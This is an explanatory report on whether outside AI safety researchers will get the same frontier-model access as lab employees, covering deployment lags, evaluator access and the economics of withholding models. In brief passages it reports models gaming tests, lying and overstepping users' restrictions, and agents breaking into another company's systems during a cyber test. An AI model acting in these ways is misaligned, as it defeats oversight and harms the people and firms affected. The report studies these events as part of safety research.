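# Will outside safety researchers get the same access to frontier AI models as the labs' own staff by default?

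## What does access parity mean, and what counts as "by default"?

Companies that develop frontier AI models, the most capable of their time, use new models internally before they sell them. Some models never go on general sale. Much of the research on AI risks happens inside these companies, but a good deal also happens in nonprofits, universities and small firms, where researchers work with whatever models the developers choose to sell or lend them.

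Suppose that in early March 2026 two researchers had to build the same experiment, a test of whether one AI model can catch another slipping a flaw into a program. One worked at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the other at a safety nonprofit. Anthropic had opened an early version of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to internal use on 24 February. In the model's system card (the developer's published technical report), Anthropic rated its abilities in software engineering and research assistance substantially above those of any model the company had trained before. The Anthropic researcher could have that model write the code. The nonprofit researcher could pay for Claude Opus 4.6, the older model used for comparison in the system card, or for a rival's product. Waiting would not have helped the nonprofit researcher much, because Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general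 sale when it announced the model, largely because of its skill at finding and exploiting security holes. Anthropic offered it to organisations that maintain important software infrastructure, for cybersecurity work only.

The nonprofit researcher reaches Claude through an API (application programming interface), which lets a program send text to the company's servers and receive text back. The model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it operates, stay with the company. Safeguards block some uses through trained refusals, filters and classifiers. For its own tests, Anthropic also keeps a "helpful-only" version trained to follow instructions without refusing. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on chosen examples to change its skills or behaviour. A chain of thought is the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Safety researchers want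 to read it because, as OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains, a monitor can more easily detect a model's intention to cheat when the model states it there.

### Nardo's definitions and the 1.2x test

In *Model access for third-parties*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the AI safety writer Cleo Nardo (2026) defines insiders as employees of a frontier developer, and outsiders as external safety researchers, third-party auditors and others "trying to make the future go well". Nardo calls the difference between the two groups' access the access gap, and defines access parity as a gap small enough not to matter.

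Nardo's list of outsiders is deliberately wide. It includes METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that test models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, but also forecasters, grantmakers, university labs and people who work on brain uploading. The core of the list is safety researchers, evaluators and auditors who do not work for a developer. Nardo leaves out the general public, while granting that things would probably go better if the public had similar access too. Nardo also excludes rival developers, because they have their own models, and governments, because they have other ways to put pressure on a company, though a few government testing bodies are listed as "maybe". Hardware suppliers count as insiders if they get the best internal models in order to design chips.

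Nardo measures the access gap by uplift, which is how many times faster a person or team works with a model than without it. The uplift gap is insiders' uplift divided by outsiders' uplift on comparable work, and Nardo proposes that parity holds while this gap stays below 1.2x. If employees work 3 times as fast with their models and outsiders work 2.5 times as fast with theirs, the gap is exactly 1.2x, so parity just fails. Nardo also frames the test as a choice for outsiders between working 20% faster with their current access and switching to insiders' access. If they would prefer the extra speed, the gap is small.

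The two versions of the test can give different results. A researcher may want to examine a model's internal states but be unable to because the API returns only text. If she writes code as fast as any insider, the ratio indicates parity. Yet she would turn down the extra 20%, because working faster would not get her the data. The choice version also requires people to value a model they have probably never used. Their answers will differ from job to job. Nardo expects outsiders to spend more of their time on work where models help less than they do with software. The 1.2x threshold is a convention that Nardo is open to revising.

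Nardo's judgement is that parity "probably won't happen by default". The post, published on 1 July 2026, is less clear about the situation at the time. It describes parity as not far from the status quo and at risk of being lost soon, but it also says that the strongest internal models were not on sale to the public and that almost none of the outsiders it lists had access to them. Perhaps the gap had been small until the spring and had just opened. The judgement is an argued guess by someone who was urging others to work for parity. A companion page in *Third-party model access* (Nardo, 2026), last edited the day after the post, still lists "How likely is model access parity by default?" among its open questions.

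### Using a model and studying it

Nardo's post is mostly about access for use, which means using a model to help with one's own research. A commenter distinguished this from access for study, which means examining the model itself, and thought the two were about equally important. Someone who wants help with research needs a strong model, plenty of usage, and few refusals. Someone who studies models needs to fine-tune them, read their internal states, or prefill their replies, which means writing the opening words of a reply and seeing how the model continues.

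A person can have access to test a model without being able to use it for their own research. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to several external groups, including government organisations, to test it for risks such as cyberattack and loss of control. METR and the UK's AI Security Institute test unreleased models in this way, but to Nardo's knowledge they cannot use the best internal models to speed up their own research. OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 with four assessors provide deeper access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessors get model checkpoints (saved versions from different points in training), source code and training data, as each evaluation requires. The agreements do not oblige OpenAI to let an assessor's colleagues use an unreleased model for their own research.

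One participant in the discussion under Nardo's post recalled that around 2023, OpenAI gave the base version of GPT-4 quite freely to outsiders who asked. A base model has been through the first, large stage of training but not the later stage that turns it into an assistant. It was good for study, but most outsiders did not want it because it was much less useful than the finished product.

A paying customer can ordinarily have a model write code all day but cannot see what goes on inside it. *Structured Access for Third Party Research* suggests that a developer could keep its weights private and still serve researchers through an API, provided that the API offered the functions their work needs, and it asks researchers which functions those are. *Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes the availability of a system from access to it, and divides access into resourcing, usability and utility.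 For example, a model that anyone may download is available to a three-person nonprofit, but the nonprofit has little access to it if it cannot pay for the hardware to run it.

### Five sources of a gap

Nardo names five ways in which a gap can arise, and ranks them by how severe they are likely to be, the worst first:

1. Non-release: the developer never sells its best model, or supplies it only to partners such as the military or hardware companies.
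2. Deployment lag: the developer does sell the model, but employees have it first, and for long enough to put outsiders at a real disadvantage.
3. Safeguards: outsiders get the model with refusals and filters that do not bind employees.
4. Cost and rate limits: outsiders may use the model, but the price or a cap on usage keeps them from running it as heavily as employees do.
5. Missing elicitation tools: employees can fine-tune a model or otherwise draw better work out of it on their own tasks, and outsiders cannot.

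This ranking applies to using a model. A ranking for studying one would have to put the fifth item near the top, because a researcher who cannot fine-tune the model or look inside it may be unable to run the experiment.

The items also overlap. Anthropic (2026) describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of one model. Fable 5 is the publicly sold version with heavier safeguards, while Mythos 5 went first to selected partners. An outsider who subscribes to Fable 5 has the model but not the Mythos 5 configuration, and that difference could be classed as either safeguards or non-release. The same person can also face both at once. Gizchina's *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed an internal "Model 2" that is stronger than Mythos 5 and not available to the public.

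Events since July give some support to the first place on the list. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources in reporting that staff at both companies worry about whether their unreleased models can ever be released safely. This is evidence of employees' fears, not of a decision by either company. The fourth place looks shakier. Nardo hoped that philanthropists would cover rising prices. Anthropic has since disclosed, in its stock market listing documents, that the value of its own Claude use at customer prices overtook its monthly personnel expenses, excluding stock awards, in April 2026. Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, reports that this value kept rising afterward and grew more than 250-fold between January and September. A nonprofit would need a much larger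 budget to match that use.

### What belongs to the default

The useful baseline for "by default" is a world in which no law, commitment, contract or campaign is meant to give outsiders access, and everything else carries on as usual. It leaves out access that campaigners talk companies into giving, because if "by default" covered everything companies end up doing, "parity by default" would mean the same as "parity". It still includes governments and security departments, because a world without them would be unrealistic.

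Commercial and competitive incentives therefore count as part of the default, whether they narrow or widen the gap in access. *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* notes that OpenAI finished the first stage of GPT-4's training about seven months before releasing the model, and kept its reasoning model o1 secret for ten months. Developers now tend to release models fairly soon after training and testing, which the post attributes largely to competition. This competition narrows the gap, even though it isn't meant to help safety researchers. Other incentives widen it. In the same listing papers that Rai describes, Anthropic tells investors that using computing power internally speeds up its development and strengthens its lead. A company that believes this has a reason to keep capacity for its own staff.

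The default also includes security restrictions that aren't aimed at outside researchers. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general sale because attackers could have used it, and OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it wanted more time to meet its own safety standards. Outside researchers didn't get access in either case, though neither company was trying to exclude them. Government controls on who may use a model also count as part of the default when their purpose is to keep the model from criminals or foreign rivals.

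"By default" excludes measures meant to give outsiders access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces such a measure, "employee-like access" for a team from METR. It links this access to a pledge the company made the month before and to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which AI companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. "By default" would also exclude a statute with the same aim. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for legislation that includes embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer.

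The baseline excludes a law that lets outside researchers in, even though it includes a government order that shuts them out, because people ask about the default to learn whether anyone needs to intervene. An answer that already assumes intervention wouldn't help them. One could object that this biases the baseline against parity, and it would be too pessimistic as a forecast of the access outsiders will really have in two years. If a programme for some other purpose happened to give safety researchers a better model, that would still count towards parity by default.

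Many real arrangements have mixed purposes. A rough test of whether one counts as "by default" is whether the company would continue it if nobody were calling for outside researchers to have access. Suppose a developer gives graduate students free API credits because it hopes to hire some of them and because people who learn on its models tend to keep using them. It would do this even if nobody were interested in outside scrutiny, so the credits are part of the default. If it reserves credits for safety research because it thinks outsiders ought to check its work, those credits are not part of the default. In both cases, the credits pay for use of a model that is already on sale, so they reduce researchers' costs but don't give them access to unreleased models.

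Programmes for vetted customers also pass the test. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to selected customers of Daybreak Red, its access tier for authorised security work. The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating* says all approved customers of that tier are due to get it within weeks. Selling such a model to professionals while keeping it from criminals is normal business practice and normal caution. A firm that tests corporate networks can qualify, and so might a safety researcher who does the same kind of work, but someone who studies whether models deceive their users has no obvious way in. Participants in the discussion of Nardo's post knew of schemes at both OpenAI and Anthropic that relax the cybersecurity safeguards for approved applicants, but of none that relaxes the safeguards on AI research.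 Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave partners access to Mythos Preview, is similar. It was certainly meant to give outsiders access, but those outsiders were responsible for critical software, and Nardo points out that better security would not have got a safety group onto the list.

Evaluations that a company allows mainly to win the trust of regulators and the public are harder to classify, because that motive looks like any other commercial incentive. There are signs of it in the METR arrangement. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, notes that AI companies present outside evaluators as a way to advance safely without slowing down, and that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who carries out the reviews. Evaluations done for reputation fall outside the default, because the company would gain nothing from them if legislators,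 campaigners and the public didn't want independent scrutiny. By contrast, a bank that insists on an independent test report before it buys a model wants to know whether the product works, so an evaluation done to win its business counts as commercially motivated.

Testing from before 2026 is difficult to sort by this rule, because companies had several reasons for it and rarely said which mattered most. The distinction matters little when it comes to using models for research. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outside evaluators under the older practice often saw only the final checkpoint, shortly before the public release. An evaluator can learn something about a nearly finished model in a few weeks, but that access does little to speed up the rest of their research.

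## How far behind lab staff have outside researchers been so far?

The deployment lag has run from a few weeks to about ten months in cases where outsiders can at least roughly date both a model's first internal use and its release. Such cases are rare because developers announce release dates but seldom publish when their own staff began using a model. For most models, outsiders can only work out a minimum lag. For example, if a testing organisation had the model four weeks before launch, employees had it at least that early.

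### From GPT-4 to GPT-5

In 2024, Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said that the capable models inside the labs were "not that far ahead" of what the public could use for free (quoted in Willison, 9 July 2024). She thought this was a new way to introduce a technology, because people could get a feel for its abilities and risks and prepare for what was coming.

By then, OpenAI had kept o1 secret for about eight months. *How useful is the information you get* puts the full period of secrecy at ten months, from November 2023, when a forerunner known as Q* already existed, to the release in September 2024. Murati may still have been right about most of what OpenAI had, because the same post describes o1 as much better than earlier models only in some areas, and Q* was a forerunner rather than the finished model. But the public had only an executive's reassurance, which it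 could not check until September.

The seven-month gap usually given for GPT-4 has a similar weakness. It runs from the end of pretraining, the first stage of training, to the release in March 2023, so OpenAI's staff did not have the finished assistant for all of that time. Some outsiders also saw the model during that period. OpenAI recruited external experts in August 2022, according to the GPT-4 system card, as quoted in miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. METR, then called ARC Evals, also tested GPT-4 before release, according to the blog AI Lab Watch.

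By 2025 the public dates were more exact but covered less of the period. METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. OpenAI staff therefore had some version of it for at least four weeks before release, and probably longer.

Commentators disagree about how long companies usually have a model before the public does. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* claims that every major model spends months inside the company before release, whereas *How useful is the information you get* holds that companies now release models soon after they finish training and testing. Both can be right, because a model exists in some form long before it is finished. OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, but outside testers had been working since early March with snapshots from different stages of its training. The lag is more than two months if counted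 from the first usable snapshot, but may be a couple of weeks if counted from the final version.

### The models of 2026

Claude Mythos Preview has the best-documented rollout of any recent model. Anthropic gave its staff access on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage the company's own systems. It had never done such a review before an internal launch. Selected partners got access in April, at least five weeks after staff, and ordinary customers never did.

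The first model on general sale that may have matched Mythos Preview was Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 rates their underlying model modestly above Mythos Preview on tests of autonomous work, and reports that Fable 5 performs about as well as Mythos 5 when its safeguards aren't triggered. By that measure, outsiders were about three and a half months behind Anthropic's staff. They waited longer for steady access. A participant in the discussion under Nardo's post recalled that Fable 5 had been available for only "the day or so", and by Nardo's account the strongest models were still off sale in late June, four months after Anthropic's staff first had Mythos Preview.

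Meanwhile, Anthropic's staff had moved on to Mythos 5. The same system card mentions "extensive internal use" of the model before its release, but gives no starting date. From 9 June, outsiders briefly had nearly the same model as the staff for most purposes, rather than only catching up to where staff had been in February. They then lost access, so the gap did not stay fixed.

On 26 June, OpenAI published its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) and opened GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of trusted partners, a limit it adopted at the US government's request. It planned to make the model generally available "in the coming weeks". METR had tested the model before 26 June, but METR (2026) does not give the day its access began, and OpenAI has not said when its own staff started using it.

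Even "first internal use" can have more than one date, as it did for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI published a mathematics paper on 1 August 2026 with results from an internal version, as it-daily's *A Look at OpenAI’s Next Flagship Model* reports. Harvey (2026), in *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, counts ten results on long-standing problems in fields such as geometry and cryptography. So someone at OpenAI was using Astra for research more than a month before its launch on 3 September. Most staff probably got it later. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an initial period of restricted deployment before OpenAI made Astra models more broadly available to employees as coding agents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a post for business customers, puts the internal rollout "weeks before launch".

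Part of Astra's delay did not widen the access gap, because OpenAI also paused some of its own staff's work with the model. In July, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Astra's release slipped by "a certain number of weeks" because everything was paused afterwards and OpenAI then took extra time over safety. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company halted certain training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new safeguards. Outsiders fell further behind only when staff could keep working with Astra before its launch, as they could once their work met the new safeguards.

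Each lag below runs from a model's earliest known internal date to its general release.

| Model | First known internal use, or end of training | First access for selected outsiders | General release | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 (end of pretraining) | Recruitment of testers began August 2022 | March 2023 | About 7 | *How useful is the information you get*; miclchen |
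| o1 | November 2023 (forerunner) | 28 August 2024 (o1-mini), 3 September (o1-preview) | 12 September 2024 (preview version) | About 10 | *How useful is the information you get*; miclchen |
| GPT-5 | Unknown | By 10 July 2025 | 7 August 2025 | At least 0.9 | miclchen |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | April 2026 (partners); testers' dates unknown | None | No general release | Anthropic |
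| Claude Fable 5 | Unknown | Unknown | 9 June 2026, then interrupted | Unknown | Anthropic; Nardo |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Unknown | Before 26 June 2026 (METR); 26 June (partners) | Planned for the weeks after 26 June 2026 | Unknown | OpenAI; METR |
| GPT-6 Astra | By 1 August 2026 | By 3 September 2026 | Within about a week of 3 September 2026 | At least 1.1 | it-daily; OpenAI |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Unknown | 30 September 2026 (restricted) | Unknown | Unknown | Press reports of Google's announcement |

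### Has the lag grown?

The lag has become more variable. The public dates don't establish that it has grown or that it has shrunk.

These figures don't show whether the gap has shrunk, because they are counted from different starting points. The two longest belong to the two oldest models, but GPT-4's is counted from the end of pretraining and o1's from a forerunner, while Mythos Preview's is counted from the day staff could use it. The wait of three and a half months for a public model comparable to Mythos Preview would be longer if it were counted from the end of pretraining. GPT-4's seven months would probably be shorter if they were counted from the day OpenAI's employees could first work with a usable version. The labs haven't published those dates, so nobody outside knows how much the figures would change.

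The case that the lag is growing rests mostly on Mythos Preview, which Anthropic called an appreciable leap over its next best model and never put on general sale. That case is serious, but a few months later OpenAI gave paying customers access to Astra about a week after launch, even though it rated Astra more dangerous in cybersecurity than any of its earlier models. Nardo expected public models to trail the best internal ones by three to six months. The wait for a model at the level of Mythos Preview falls within that range. The known minimum lag for Astra is well below it, though the true lag could be longer.

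Outsiders don't know both the exact date of first staff use and the exact date of general release for any of these eight models. Mythos Preview is the only one with an exact date for first internal use, and it has no general release. Companies also choose which internal dates to publish. Anthropic gave the 24 February date while explaining how carefully it had reviewed the model beforehand. OpenAI's "weeks before launch" comes from a sales page, where it introduces examples of employees' work with Astra. Both may be accurate, but a company has little reason to volunteer a start date that would make its model seem old to customers.

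The meaning of "release" has also changed. It was reasonable to give GPT-4 a single release date in March 2023, but GPT-6 Astra has several. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got the model first, followed by general customers. OpenAI restricted advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to come later. Astra's release date therefore depends on what a researcher studies, and is different for automated hacking than for flattery.

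The lag can also depend on where the researcher lives. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It finds that the companies sometimes released models later in the EU and UK than elsewhere, or not there at all. In those cases, a lag based on the first release anywhere understates the wait for researchers there.

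The gap is smaller than any single row suggests, because outsiders can buy access from every company that sells it, while insiders get early access only to their own employer's models. In March 2026, for example, OpenAI employees could not use Mythos Preview either, so outsiders were behind Anthropic's staff but not necessarily behind every other developer's staff.

Murati's description, which compared internal models with free ones, would have fitted Anthropic badly that same month, when even paying customers could not use a model close to its best internal one. It would have fitted OpenAI better in mid-September, when customers had received Astra within weeks of most employees, though OpenAI was also working on a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it later held back.

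### Customers, evaluators and researchers with neither kind of access

The table shows the lag for paying customers, which most safety researchers also face for most of their work. They get a model when the public does, and can use it only in ways the terms and safeguards allow.

Evaluators with pre-release access usually get a model only shortly before the public does. miclchen's list includes only models with a disclosed or approximate access duration. Claude Opus 4.6 compiled it and its human author spot-checked and corrected it, so individual entries deserve some caution. METR had a checkpoint of GPT-4.5 for 7 days. The UK's AI Security Institute had 8 days for Claude Opus 4.5 and 3 working days for Claude Opus 4.6. SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, assessed two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 over 8 days. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers at least 20 business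 days appropriate for most evaluations of this kind. GPT-5 has the longest documented window among recent models, with METR receiving its first checkpoint just 20 business days before release.

These windows leave little time even for testing. Apollo Research received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, twelve days before launch, and declined to give a formal assessment because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop.

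Outside evaluators can still get more access than paying customers. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version without the usual safeguards, and the model's raw chain of thought.

METR says OpenAI provided this access "for this evaluation". METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. The model cheated so often that the result depended on how METR counted the cheating. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 if it counted as success, which is beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks. METR considered none of its figures a robust measurement. Nothing in METR's account suggests that its wider staff could use GPT-5.6 Sol before the launch to write code for other research projects.

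The conditions of access differ too. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. METR understood their review as a check for confidential information and changed none of its conclusions, but it acknowledged that OpenAI could legally block conclusions that relied on non-public information. An employee who uses a new model to debug an experiment doesn't need to agree on publication terms with another organisation.

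OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited safety and security researchers to apply by 10 January 2025 for early access to its next frontier models. It suggested that they build evaluations or develop controlled demonstrations of dangerous abilities, both of which involve testing the new models. It called the arrangement flexible, but a researcher with an unrelated project, such as a method for monitoring older models, would have had to argue that the project counted as exploring the safety of the new ones.

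Early access to one model also doesn't guarantee good access to another after launch. A commenter on Nardo's post said that Apollo Research did not have a version of Fable 5 without the model's strict safeguards on AI research. Only months earlier, Apollo had tested Opus 4.6 before Anthropic released it.

Evaluators' access has also been irregular. According to AI Lab Watch, METR tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023 and then apparently had no special access for some time, although many people in AI safety assumed it routinely saw models before release. miclchen's list shows METR testing OpenAI's models again from late summer 2024. Google DeepMind shared two Gemini models with outside testers, apparently including the UK institute, but kept the models' safety training in place and did not allow fine-tuning.

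Researchers who are neither evaluators nor approved partners have to wait for a model to go on general sale, and rely on what others publish until then. *How useful is the information you get* notes that Anthropic released evaluation results for Mythos Preview about a month after staff began using the model, so outsiders had some idea of its abilities but couldn't try it. The post estimates that private information from inside an AI company is worth about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future, not counting the advantage of using the newest models to speed up research.

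During the GPT-5.6 preview, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz had to rely on OpenAI's evidence because he did not yet have access to the model. In *GPT-5.6*, he picked out signs in the company's system card that the model lied and overstepped users' restrictions, and wrote that he looked forward to trying it once he had access.

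## Will developers keep selling their best models?

A deployment lag ends only if the developer eventually sells the model. Mythos Preview never went on general sale, and the next strong model may not either. After finishing each model, a developer has to decide whether selling access is worth more than keeping the model for its own staff.

Developers earn revenue by selling access to their models, which they bill by the token, a unit of text. Sales also win customers who might otherwise choose a rival's product, and show investors that expensive research produces income. Investors mattered a great deal in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic were both aiming to list on the stock market. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes them trying to convince Wall Street that their businesses were growing fast, while assuring governments that their models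 did not pose unacceptable risks.

A developer that keeps a model to itself can run its own experiments on chips that would otherwise serve customers. It also prevents rivals from copying the model and avoids lawsuits and scandals over what customers do with it.

### When withholding pays

Suppose customers would buy q chip-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) while the model is new, at a price of s dollars each. The same chip-hour would be worth v dollars in the company's own research. The company pays for the chip and its electricity either way, so those costs drop out of the comparison. M is the value of the extra market share and investor confidence that come with the sale. F is the cost of having the model on sale at all, including business lost to copies, legal claims, and the work of building safeguards. A developer that cares only about profit withholds the model when:

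q × (s − v) + M < F

All the numbers in this table are invented, and M is $200 million throughout.

| Invented case | Chip-hours sold | Price per chip-hour | Value of a chip-hour used internally | Cost of release (F) | Net gain from selling | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 million | $10 | $6 | $300 million | $300 million | Sell |
| Internal value doubles | 100 million | $10 | $12 | $300 million | −$300 million | Withhold at this price |
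| Developer raises its price | 50 million | $16 | $12 | $300 million | $100 million | Sell to fewer customers |
| Cost of release rises | 50 million | $16 | $12 | $500 million | −$100 million | Withhold |

When chips become more valuable internally, the developer's natural response is to charge more for its model and stop selling it only if too few customers will pay the higher price. Scarce chips are therefore more likely to make a model expensive than unavailable, which is a problem for outsiders' budgets. Most of the risks of release, however, come with the first few customers, because one rival with an account can start copying the model and one criminal with an account can cause a scandal. If a developer takes a model off general sale entirely, these risks are probably a large part of the reason.

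The hardest number to estimate is v. The return on a chip-hour of research comes later, through a better next model, so its value depends on what executives believe about the future of AI. A company that expects its next model to transform the economy might set v far above what any customer would pay, and nobody outside the company could show that it was wrong.

### The pull of revenue

Dean Ball, a policy writer and former White House adviser on AI, argues that developers recoup a significant share of a frontier model's training costs in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink (quoted in Willison, 2026). Ball was objecting to delays from US government limits on releases, but a developer that never sells the model loses all the revenue from this period.

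In *Model Release Exhaustion*, the investor Tomasz Tunguz puts the median time between large steps at the frontier at about 3.5 months, or 15 weeks, using data that begin in November 2025. If a model earned its high-margin income evenly over those 15 weeks and rivals kept to their own schedules, each week of delay would cost the developer about 7% of that income, and a month would cost more than a quarter.

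OpenAI's prices are consistent with Ball's account. According to Exame's *GPT-6.2 Astra e Sol* (2026), OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. That is 20% less than the price of GPT-6 Astra, released eleven weeks earlier. Competition may have forced the cut, or the new model may cost less to run.

The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing sceptic of the AI boom, doubts that developers have much margin to protect. Fortune (2026) quotes his view that the companies are all building more or less the same product, so price wars and high operating costs leave them with low or even negative margins. However, *Who Captures the Value If AI Inference Becomes Cheap?*, by lesbarclays, cites Bloomberg figures showing that OpenAI's compute margin, roughly the share of revenue left after paying for the computing that serves customers,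 rose from 35% in January 2024 to 70% in October 2025. Marcus could still be right about the companies as a whole, because he also counts the cost of training new models. But a developer has already paid to train a model by the time it decides whether to release it, so the relevant margin is the one on serving customers. A company that loses money overall needs that income even more.

Ball also points out that the companies building data centres assume they can sell AI services to nearly the whole world. He thinks nobody would spend $100 billion on data centres to serve a hundred approved firms. A developer could use the same data centres for its own research, but it would have to find investors willing to pay for that without the sales.

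Competition also pushes developers to sell their best models. *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (Axios, 2026) reports that when Anthropic held back Mythos Preview in April, the company's Logan Graham expected other companies to release models with similar abilities within 6 to 18 months. OpenAI began selling Astra about five months later. OpenAI rated Astra "critical", which Axios explains means it can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI limited the strongest of those abilities to trusted testers but sold the rest of the model. A company that withholds a model for a year therefore risks losing customers to a competitor, and may not keep the ability off the market for long.

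This pressure depends on at least one rival continuing to sell. If every developer kept its newest model internal, the older models would remain the best on the market, and the companies could keep charging high prices for them. Each would still gain by selling its newest model, so they would probably need an agreement not to. Related agreements have now been proposed. In September, Amodei called for the industry to slow frontier development so that safety work could keep up, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the idea, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Altman has also praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on development. Both proposals concern how fast companies build models rather than whether they sell them, but a developer that no longer fears being overtaken can wait longer before a release.

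### Scarce chips and copied models

In *Cut Off*, Anton Leicht argues that access to frontier AI will soon be scarce and selective. He says AI differs from ordinary software, where another licence costs the seller almost nothing, because every extra thousand tokens takes up chips that somebody else could have used. Developers have repeatedly run short of chips, and Anthropic had to look for spare capacity in other companies' data centres, including one belonging to its rival xAI.

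Leicht doubts that better efficiency will solve this, because it makes last year's abilities cheap while the newest abilities keep getting more expensive. The history of Mythos partly supports him. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model Claude Mythos with dramatically higher scores* quotes leaked company drafts that call the model "very expensive for us to serve". Anthropic wanted to make it much more efficient before any general release, so it had a reason to wait besides the model's skill at hacking. GPT-6.2 Astra is a counterexample, at least among models on sale. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó dos modelos nuevos para ChatGPT* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the model scores 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI chose the tests, and its announcement included no independent measurements.

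Leicht's other main reason is distillation, in which a rival sends many questions and tasks to a model through its API and trains its own model on the answers. The rival can then reproduce some of the original's abilities without repeating all the research behind them. Leicht cites reports that distillation accounts for part of the success of companies such as China's DeepSeek, which he places six to nine months behind the frontier. He doubts that developers can tolerate it for long, because they would have to earn back their research costs in the six months before a copy appears.

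For the newest models, that argument is weaker than it looks. If the frontier takes a large step every 3.5 months, a model is past its most profitable period by the time a copy arrives six months later. Distillation does more damage to the steady sales of older models, and it gives competitors a better starting point for their next ones. The risk of distillation could still justify withholding a model whose main value is the research lead it gives its owner, because selling the model puts that lead at risk and the token revenue may not make up for it.

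A developer can also make copying harder without taking the model off sale. Leicht expects stricter identity checks and tighter limits on what new customers can do. He adds that many employees of frontier companies consider distillation a fairly straightforward problem of usage rules and monitoring. Such measures would let a known safety organisation buy the model, but they could still hinder its work. In the usage logs, a researcher who sends a model hundreds of thousands of prompts to map its behaviour may look much like a company copying it.

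In the future Leicht describes, the US security services get a new model first, then trusted defenders, then firms that pass strict checks. Everyone else gets it a few months after development, although many people can use it only through limited products or can't afford enough tokens to use it well. His argument is therefore more a reason to expect longer delays and unequal access than to expect developers to keep their best models internal for good.

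### When research is worth more than sales

The argument that companies will permanently stop releasing their best models assumes that a model's value to the company will rise faster than its value to customers. As models get better at AI research, a company can use its chips to build a stronger model, which then makes the next round of research more productive. But customers will also pay more for a better model, so improvement alone doesn't make withholding more attractive.

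Anthropic's "Model 2" shows that a developer may use a model heavily without planning to sell it. Staff use it alongside Mythos 5 for coding, longer autonomous tasks, and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 is one of the exploratory versions it routinely trains and does not intend to release.

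This isn't strong evidence that Anthropic is withholding its best models. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that the internal model's improvement over Mythos 5 is much smaller than the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Preparing a model for sale takes money and effort, which a modest improvement may not justify. Employees still have a better model than any outsider can buy, whatever the company's reasons.

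Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, warns about a more extreme case in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Nardo's *Model access for third-parties* cites Kokotajlo on the dangers of a large gap between what insiders and the public can use, including concentration of power and a public that does not realize what is happening. His warning is about the harm secrecy would do and doesn't show that secrecy would be profitable, but v could become enormous in the situation he describes, because a company close to AGI might see little point in selling access to the system that could put it permanently ahead.

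Most employees might lose access in that situation too. A commenter on Nardo's post thought it plausible that companies would restrict their best models to a shrinking group of staff, possibly in a secret unit. A safety researcher at the leading company could then have almost as little access as one at a nonprofit.

### Was the mid-2026 generation the last on general sale?

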